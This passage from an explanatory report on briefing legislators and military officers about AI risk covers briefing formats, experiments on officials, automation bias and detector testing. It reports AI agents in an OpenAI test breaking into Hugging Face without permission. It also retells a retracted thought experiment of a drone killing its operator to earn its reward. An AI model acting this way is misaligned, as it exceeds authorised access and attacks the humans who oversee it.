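| Hacking by people with AI's help | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

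A briefer who is much more worried about loss of control might rate its likelihood 3 instead of 1. That would raise its total to 16 and its share of the time from just under five minutes to just under six. So two people who disagree strongly about takeover can agree on nearly the same timetable.

Someone who fears extinction could fairly object that the scale produces this agreement by treating the death of everyone as only one point worse than a ruined life. Ranking risks by expected deaths would give a very different answer. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, the invented sceptic who put its chance at 0.09% over twenty years would still have to count 7.2 million expected deaths, which would justify spending nearly the whole hour on it. But the 0.09% comes from multiplying four guesses, and the committee would learn far less from its fortieth minute on takeover than from its first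 minute on fraud. The scale is a compromise between these considerations. A briefer who finds it too crude can set a minimum of ten minutes for any risk with a severity of 3 and take the extra time from the other risks.

The evidence score has a similar weakness, because it takes time away from new dangers that nobody has studied yet. When there is little evidence about a danger, the briefer should use the time to explain what experts disagree about and which finding would settle the disagreement.

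Hacking and loss of control can share their ten minutes, since the Hugging Face attack illustrates both. It makes sense to put them after fraud, which members already hear about from constituents. If the questionnaire shows that the committee already understands one topic, its minutes can go to another. Local events may also add a topic. In a Gallup poll that ZNetwork cites, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and a committee considering an application for one will ask about water and electricity.

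## Briefing legislators

A legislator can learn about AI from a three-day course, a hearing, an adviser who spends a year in her office, or a campaigner who asks for a half-hour meeting. These formats differ in how many people they reach, how much those people learn, what they cost and who chooses the speakers. Several of the best-known programmes in Washington teach staff instead of members, because staff do most of the detailed work on bills.

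### Courses, advisers, hearings and private meetings

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a boot camp for congressional staff. It admitted 24 to 32 people a year from 2022 to 2024, enough for at most 6% of the 535 members' offices. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for August 2026, lists fifteen sessions in three days, on subjects from chips and data to hospitals, schools and national security. One hour was on making AI safe and robust, and the last session was on AI agents. No session title refers to the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier. Organisers have to book speakers well in advance, so a course like this is better for teaching how AI works than for explaining recent events.

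A fellowship teaches one office at a time, but in much more depth. An outside organisation selects someone with technical training, pays all or most of the salary, and places that person with a member or a committee, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, specialises in AI and other new technologies. A fellow can answer a question on the day of a vote and may help write the bill, but the office can lose the fellow's knowledge when the year ends.

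In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine forums on AI with more than 150 experts, all closed to the press. At the first, which the heads of several of the largest technology companies attended, senators could not question the speakers directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected. Executives may be more willing to admit doubts in a closed meeting, but outsiders cannot check what they said there. The organisers did publish written statements. The forums led to a road map in May 2024 that recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. Congress's earlier working groups on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to the Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

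Hearings are usually public, and anyone who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution. Members typically get about five minutes each for questions, which is too short to learn how a technology works but can be enough to get a fact out of a company. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, suggests that members ask AI companies which models they are training now and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

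The British Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) since 1989. Its advisers interview researchers, have outside experts review each draft, and publish short briefings that explain the evidence without recommending a policy. All members and the public can read them. The drawback is that a briefing can take months to prepare. The US Congress had a larger office of the same kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

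Campaigners also brief British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, wrote that very few of the lawmakers she met were up to date on AI. By December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is impressive for a small organisation, but members who agree to such a meeting may already be worried about AI, and they can sign without knowing much about it.

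| Format | Reach | Depth | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University boot camp | About 30 staff a year | Three days on many topics | The host's money and three days of staff time | The host chooses the speakers, some of whom run companies |
| Fellowship | One office per fellow | About a year | A salary, usually from donors | Depends on the donors and on who selects the fellows |
| Closed forum | Potentially the whole Senate | A few hours per topic | Little money, but much of the leaders' time | Organisers choose the speakers, and outsiders cannot listen |
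| Hearing | One committee and the public | Minutes per member | Little | Each party usually invites witnesses, and anyone can check the record |
| Parliamentary office | Every member | A few pages | Permanent staff | High, because the legislature pays and outsiders review the text |
| Campaigner's private briefing | Members who agree to meet | Usually under an hour | The campaign's money | Low, because the campaigner wants a particular result |

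### Experiments on officials

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email stressed ethics or technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

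In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff found that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background email and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that the two work equally well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention, not changes in belief. The percentages are relative to the response rate for the background email. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to that email (an invented figure), 64 would have responded to the expert information and 67 to a story.

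Well-staffed legislatures responded more than those that meet for only a few weeks a year. The Schiffs point out that this is a problem, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Email is cheap, but a briefer who relies on it will mostly reach people who already have help. The results also date from before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. Both these results and the survey that 129 legislators answered that winter provide little information about the offices that did not respond.

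The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions in *Legislating while Learning* (2018), a study of briefings about military veterans, rather than AI, in a southern US state legislature. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, an official group of members interested in veterans, offered private briefings to 76 legislators, and all accepted. Zelizer had picked 16 bills and randomly chosen four for each legislator to hear about. The staffer gave the legislator a short printed report on each of the four, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost.

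Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Across the 304 combinations of a legislator and a briefed bill, that amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for roughly every five legislators the staffer visited. The effect came mainly from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, while those who rarely supported them hardly changed.

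One bill had a serious drafting error at the time of the briefings. Legislators briefed on it were less likely to cosponsor it (62%, compared with 78% of the others) and less likely to vote for it (76%, compared with 93%). Zelizer finds this reassuring because it suggests that information can also reduce support, though he acknowledges that a single bill, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some of these legislators may have been acting on an outdated briefing.

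The messenger may matter too. A year later, in the same legislature, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had the caucus staffer brief some members and a disabled veteran who campaigned for such bills give others the same information, as they report in *The Limits of Lobbying*. Members who received no briefing supported 16.3% of the bills, compared with 13.5% after a briefing from the campaigner and 26.7% after one from the staffer. But the staffer had, by chance, explained two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's effect to 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information works when it comes from a staffer but not from a lobbyist, which is consistent with their results but not established by them. In three further experiments, higher-education lobbyists sent information to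 about 200 legislators in a northern state, mostly by email, and had no detectable effect on what the legislators posted on Twitter.

A briefing can influence people who never attended it. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, found that legislators take cues from colleagues, so changing one legislator's mind can change others'. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes evidence that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A briefer with little time may therefore do best to start with the member whom colleagues already ask about technology, but any mistake in that briefing will also spread.

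The most lasting effect comes from an experiment on Brazilian mayors, who can act without waiting for a majority. Researchers invited mayors at a national convention to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a simple and effective policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports that informing mayors made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Columbia Business School puts the increase at 33% among officials who attended, measured 15 to 24 months later. Together, the figures imply that about 30% would have used the letters anyway. In a separate experiment, mayors were willing to pay for research findings, changed their beliefs in response to them, and valued larger studies more.

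Reminder letters are cheap, and mayors who attended the session took home printed instructions for the next step. Few AI policies are as simple. Only the Schiffs' experiment concerned AI, so these experiments don't show how much a briefing improves a legislator's understanding of AI.

### Who pays the teacher

Stanford HAI raises money from philanthropists and from companies that pay to join its affiliate programme. US ethics rules require congressional staff to disclose publicly who paid for a trip such as the boot camp. In their 2026 welcome letter, the hosts told staff that lasting American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. They may well be right, but they also have an interest in saying so, because Stanford would expect to receive some of that money.

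The speakers included Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Three months later, Congress was considering adding stricter limits on AI chip exports to China to the annual defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Staff had good reason to hear from Huang because he knows a great deal about chips, but they also needed to know what Nvidia wanted from Congress and to hear from someone who wanted the opposite.

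Two fellowship programmes were criticised in 2023 over their funding. Politico reported that Horizon depended on money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would bring the funder's worries about catastrophic AI into congressional offices. Politico then reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate. Horizon and AAAS both said that their donors did not control the fellows. Donors can still influence a programme without giving orders, because the organisers need them to renew the grant. An office can reduce this influence by interviewing candidates itself and keeping a fellow away from bills that directly affect a donor.

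When AI companies warn about their own technology, critics suspect them of seeking money or advantage, as critics did after the 2023 extinction statement. A frightening model may attract investors, and a complicated licensing rule may hurt a start-up more than a large company with its own lawyers. Some allies of the industry suspect a political motive instead. They described the September 2026 warnings as a campaign to help Democrats pass strong regulation.

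Defenders reply that a company takes a risk when it tells customers and regulators that its product is dangerous. Many people who give the same warning have no product to sell, and some have given up money to speak. Anthropic says that its safety and policy work is genuine. The charge about start-ups is weaker when a bill covers only the developers of frontier models, since the cost falls mainly on large companies. But the critics have a point about how companies behave. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed oversight while sometimes warning privately against rules they consider too burdensome. A legislator can ask a company for its written comments on a bill and compare them with its speeches.

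AI money also went into the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which prefers light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These win rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Members who benefited from either group may find it harder to listen to the other side, so a briefer should know who they are before the meeting.

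### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, warned on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

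Coxon's sentence gave members useful information about what some AI developers believe, and his colleagues' replies confirmed it. But like the 2023 extinction statement, it didn't include a probability or explain how the disaster would happen. The attack on Hugging Face, which outside investigators had described two weeks earlier, was better evidence about AI itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the attack, and Hawley's subcommittee opened an investigation. Wiblin believes the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. He may be right, but the two came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

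Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told reporters that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Yet Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and many other experts had spoken at the closed forums that autumn. Perhaps most members had not attended, had forgotten what they heard, or took the danger seriously only when an insider quit.

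Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks. He already supported a ban on superintelligence, so members had reason to ask who else would speak. A closed meeting lets members ask basic questions without embarrassment. The organiser could still publish the speakers' names, their funding and any written claims without revealing who asked what.

Many members responded with proposals close to what they already wanted. Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch", a means for people to shut an AI system down. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, called for prudent policymaking and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". This resembles Zelizer's finding that information mostly influences people who are already sympathetic, though the responses in Congress that week were not part of an experiment.

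Republican doubts mostly concerned Coxon's motives. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. But Cruz also called the subject "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

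Some Democrats had doubts too. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me", which is an example of cue-taking. A briefer who opened with extinction would have lost credibility with this lawmaker, who still agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better.

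The alarm led to very little legislation. The House had four more working days before the election, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards. By 28 September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

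That month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan also includes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. A briefer should ask whether a system has to meet every criterion or only one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already entered secured systems without permission, so if one criterion is enough, the ban could cover models that companies have already built as well as future ones.

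### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so it does not measure concern about losing control of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash's effect in key races to anger about data centres.

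Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only require approval or deal with zoning. Both qualifications are fair, although Cato favours free markets and opposes a national ban.

The new members will need different briefings. Someone who campaigned on electricity prices may know the local power grid well but little about AI agents. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote major AI laws in their states before winning seats in the House. Colleagues will probably look to them for advice, so they need accurate information early, including the best arguments against their own bills.

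By 1 December Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who expected to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule it out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers, Lau and colleagues report. Members of both parties had launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, and Moran is one of its leaders. The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. If it hires staff to brief members, it will resemble the arrangement that Zelizer tested, and researchers could randomly assign which bills the staff explain to which members.

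The pending FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. House Republicans hoped to pass a bill co-written by Obernolte before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that this bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and describes it as an attempt to lock in weak regulation.

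The president can still veto what the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests working around the veto with hearings, measures that both parties already support, and provisions added to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget. The need for Republican votes is a reason to prepare briefing material that a Republican could use, even for a meeting that a Democrat arranged.

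### A one-page briefing

Zelizer's staffer gave legislators a short report on each bill, and the same format suits AI if each claim also has a date and a confidence level. A briefer can prepare it as follows:

1. **Choose one decision.** Ask the member's office what she has to decide next, such as whether to support a clause. Leave out anything that would not affect the decision, however interesting it is.
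2. **Date every claim.** Name the system, the test or incident, and the source. If the bill itself may change, give the date of the version.
3. **State confidence as a number.** "Likely" means different things to different people, while "80%" can turn out to be wrong and lets the briefer keep score. Add the reason in a few words.
4. **Name someone who disagrees.** Choose a person with relevant knowledge and state the objection in a form that person would accept. Explain what the member should do differently if the objection is right.
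5. **Set a date to return.** Agree on it before leaving, and name any event that should bring it forward.

The page should also state who pays the briefer and which outcome the briefer wants. The example below is for a member deciding whether to support mandatory incident reporting. Its percentages are one briefer's estimates.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 December 2026 |
| Decision | Should you support a clause that makes frontier AI developers report serious safety incidents to the government? |
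| What happened | In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. (99%: OpenAI and outside investigators agree.) |
| What the clause would change | It would have made OpenAI report the trouble its agents caused inside the company in early July. (50%: this depends on how the bill defines a serious incident.) |
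| What to expect | By 30 June 2027 another AI company or testing body will disclose that its agents entered an outside system without permission. (80%: several did so in 2026.) |
| Cost | Ask the sponsor for an estimate, including the cost to smaller developers. |
| Dissent | Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack entirely. If she is right, consider adding security standards to the bill. |
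| Next meeting | 1 March 2027, or within a week of any change to the clause |

The 50% is the most useful number on this page because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI did not realise for days that its agents were attacking another company. A member who reads this may ask for a duty to monitor agents as well as a duty to report.

The briefer should return on the agreed date even if little seems to have happened. In Zelizer's experiment, legislators who heard about the flawed bill were still less likely to vote for it after the sponsor corrected it. On 1 March the briefer can bring the same page with the changes marked, cross out any claim that no longer holds, and ask the member whether her answer has changed.

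## Briefing the military

A military briefing has to cover what people do with a machine's advice as well as what the machine can do, because armed forces both buy AI and use it under pressure. An officer may have ten seconds to decide whether to fire, which leaves less chance to correct a misunderstanding of AI than when a legislator writes a bad clause that colleagues can amend.

Officers often first see a system in a demonstration where the vendor has chosen the place, the weather and the targets. CNA's *What is AI?* (2019), a panel discussion at a US defence research organisation, included a warning that AI is not an "off the shelf, ready-to-use" application. After the purchase, opponents will try to make the system fail, a problem that AI for detecting tumours does not face. An army can repaint its tanks, build decoys and jam radio links, and it will change tactics again when it learns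 what the system looks for.

Crews can trust a system too much. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) adds that established practice had been to default to the automatic settings.

Crews can also reject a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, teaching crews only to distrust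 machines would not have helped the Vincennes crew, though it might have helped the Patriot crews.

### What JASON told the Pentagon in 2017

JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, often on secret subjects. The Pentagon's research office asked the group to explain recent advances in AI and how they related to AGI, and JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The group relied on unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes.

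JASON's main advice was to separate AI built for particular tasks from AGI. The group expected task-specific AI to be integral to most future defence systems and considered AGI "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the Pentagon. It wrote that claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. JASON cited no survey to support this, but quoted the Stanford panel that had found no imminent threat in 2016.

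The group also pointed out that "autonomy" can mean either the freedom to set one's own goals or merely the ability to follow complicated rules without help. JASON's examples of military autonomy included a South Korean sentry robot that asks people for a password and can shoot those who do not give it. The robot is dangerous but has no goals of its own. The distinction is still useful in a briefing, although AI agents now blur it.

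JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. That may have been true in 2017, but within six years companies were selling general-purpose models, and by 2024 the Pentagon was using one. JASON had treated the small size of AGI research as a reason for low concern, but the general-purpose models came out of deep learning, the mainstream field it had told the Pentagon to follow closely. The number of people who say they work on a goal is therefore a poor guide to how soon somebody will reach it. People still dispute whether JASON was right about the existential threat, but the small size of AGI research no longer supports its view.

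JASON contradicted itself on self-driving vehicles. In its summary, it described them as limited "less by technology than by policy". But in its chapter on military uses, it wrote that self-driving cars were only becoming acceptable in easy environments, and that driverless military ground vehicles would need "at least a decade of challenging work". The chapter came much closer to what happened with civilian cars, so an official who read only the summary would have been misled.

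JASON's warnings about engineering have held up best. It judged deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", including reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It advised the Pentagon to employ enough of its own experts to be a "smart buyer". It also observed that, increasingly, only large organisations could afford cutting-edge AI research. By 2026 the Pentagon was in court with one of these organisations.

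News sites turned JASON's cautious statements into firm ones. Headlines included Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* and ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, although JASON had ruled nothing out. Defence researchers continued to set general AI aside. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), for example, limited a study to "Narrow AI not General AI". That is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but readers can easily assume that the researchers had examined and dismissed a subject they had only left out.

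### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised two days of talks by almost 70 speakers. Its original wording, reproduced by Gizmodo Australia, described "one simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a person giving the final permission to fire. According to this account, the drone killed the operator who was refusing permission because its training had rewarded it for destroying the sites. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

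Other outlets repeated the story as fact. PC Gamer told readers that it had happened during a simulation, and *Skynet goes rogue*, from the trade outlet Defence Connect, called it a test. Hamilton later told the society's magazine that he "misspoke", Aviacionline reported. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* quotes the correction: "We've never run that experiment." Hamilton added that the outcome was still plausible. By 3 June the press was reporting the retraction, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023).

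The story passed from a speech to a summary to dozens of articles. None of the writers had seen a test, so all the articles rested on one piece of evidence, a colonel's remark as two reporters had understood it. A briefer who hears a story like this should trace it to the first person who told it and ask which software the testers used, where and when they ran it, how many times, and who else was present. A real simulation leaves records that answer these questions.

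A careful listener could also have noticed a puzzle in the story. If the drone needed the operator's permission to fire, it could not have fired at the operator, and if it didn't need permission, it could have destroyed the missile site without killing the operator. The puzzle would be resolved if the drone lost points for disobeying an order it had received, but anyone who had run the simulation would have known whether it did.

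The correction doesn't rule out that AI systems could act against their operators. Hamilton's scenario illustrates a real concern, that a system may pursue what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted. A thought experiment can explain that concern but isn't evidence for it, because the author decides how it ends. For evidence, a briefer can use the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where outside investigators had the agents' transcripts.

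### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wing tips to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

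In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. They also measured each participant's background in AI by combining familiarity with the subject, factual knowledge, and experience of programming or using AI.

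People in the middle of the scale were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an AI. The table gives Horowitz and Kahn's estimates of how often they did so, with other factors held at their averages.

| Measure of background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
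| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could do harm by moving a wary beginner into the group that relies on AI most. The experiment does not establish this, because nobody in it received a lesson, and people who already knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too.

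Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The right-hand end of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues also estimate how often each group followed the AI in rounds where its advice was wrong, adjusting for background and practice scores. Their estimates are 8.3% for the cadets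 (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals do not fit this. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds would have had AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The researchers count 516. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those, and they record 229 rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of those 229 rounds the AI probably agreed with them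 and they had nothing to change. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but it does not show that they ignore good advice.

It is also hard to know why the cadets did better, because West Point both selects them and teaches them about AI, and they answered three years after the public did. Cadets did change their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had finished testing as for one that had not, which suggests good judgement. Whether the adviser had finished testing made almost no difference to the comparison group.

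Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, and serving officers may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko on US military attitudes, which found some trust in AI in principle and conservative views on how to use and supervise it. Those attitudes may weaken during a night shift with a system that has been right 200 times in a row. Improving a system can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

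### From a demonstration to an operational test

By April 2018 the US military was already using algorithms in Iraq and Syria to identify targets faster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). The best-known system is Maven, which searches images and other data for objects such as vehicles. Kahn and colleagues report that a unit of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In 2026 US forces used Maven extensively in the war against Iran.

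Those achievements concern speed and staffing, not accuracy. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60% and could fall below 30% in snow. Newer versions may be much better, but these old figures show a drop in snow that a demonstration on a clear day would have hidden. They don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

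JASON explained in 2017 why such gaps arise. Developers usually set aside part of their data, train the system on the rest, and report its accuracy on the part they set aside. If none of the data includes snow, the score doesn't measure how well the system works in snow. An accuracy score also counts all errors equally, although mistaking an ambulance for a tank is much worse than mistaking a tractor for a rock. JASON wanted testers to go beyond the conditions in the requirements and look for unexpected weaknesses.

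An officer can ask how far a system has come along a path like this:

1. The buyer chooses the test data and keeps them from the vendor until the test.
2. Ordinary soldiers use the system at night, in bad weather and over poor radio links. Testers report each condition separately, because an average can hide a failure.
3. A team plays the enemy, using decoys and camouflage and knowing how the system works.
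4. Testers compare soldiers who have the system with soldiers who do not, and count the decisions that each group gets right.
5. The buyer repeats the tests after each update, because the results apply to only one version.

Many systems that do well at the first step will fail at the third, even if the vendor is honest, because a company cannot easily rehearse against an enemy who studies its product. Testing also delays soldiers' access to useful systems, so an army at war may sensibly accept a supply-planning tool after the second step but insist on all five for a system that selects targets.

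### Why a detector that is 95% accurate can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. A vendor offers a detector that is "95% accurate", which here means it flags 95% of launchers and ignores 95% of other vehicles. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the ten launchers. It will also flag 5% of the 9,990 other vehicles, which is 499.5 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its 509 alarms will be real.

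The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (d × r) ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)),

where d is the share of targets that the detector flags, f is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake, and r is the share of all objects that are targets. The same detector gives very different results as targets become rarer:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
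|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |

A vendor's demonstration may resemble the top row, because watching thousands of lorries go by would bore the audience. A real search is usually closer to the bottom row. For half the alarms in such a search to be real, the detector could mistakenly flag only about one in 1,050 ordinary vehicles, instead of one in 20. Accuracy is not a very helpful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of these vehicles. Officers should ask for d and f separately, and estimate r for their own mission.

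A detector can be very useful even if 98% of its alarms are false. If an analyst needs a minute per picture, checking all 10,000 would take 167 hours, but checking only the 509 that raised alarms would take eight and a half. An officer who rejected the detector because most of its alarms are false would give up that large saving in time. But if the same detector fired a weapon at each alarm, it would hit about 53 wrong vehicles for every launcher it hit.

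The analyst's check is useful only if it is independent of the detector. If the analyst is also right 95% of the time, and makes mistakes on different pictures from the detector, about 9 launchers and 25 other vehicles will pass both checks. Around a quarter of the remaining targets would then be real, which is much better but still far too few for an attack. An analyst who has learned to trust the detector will let more of its mistakes through, and an enemy with good decoys can fool both.

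### Anthropic and the Pentagon

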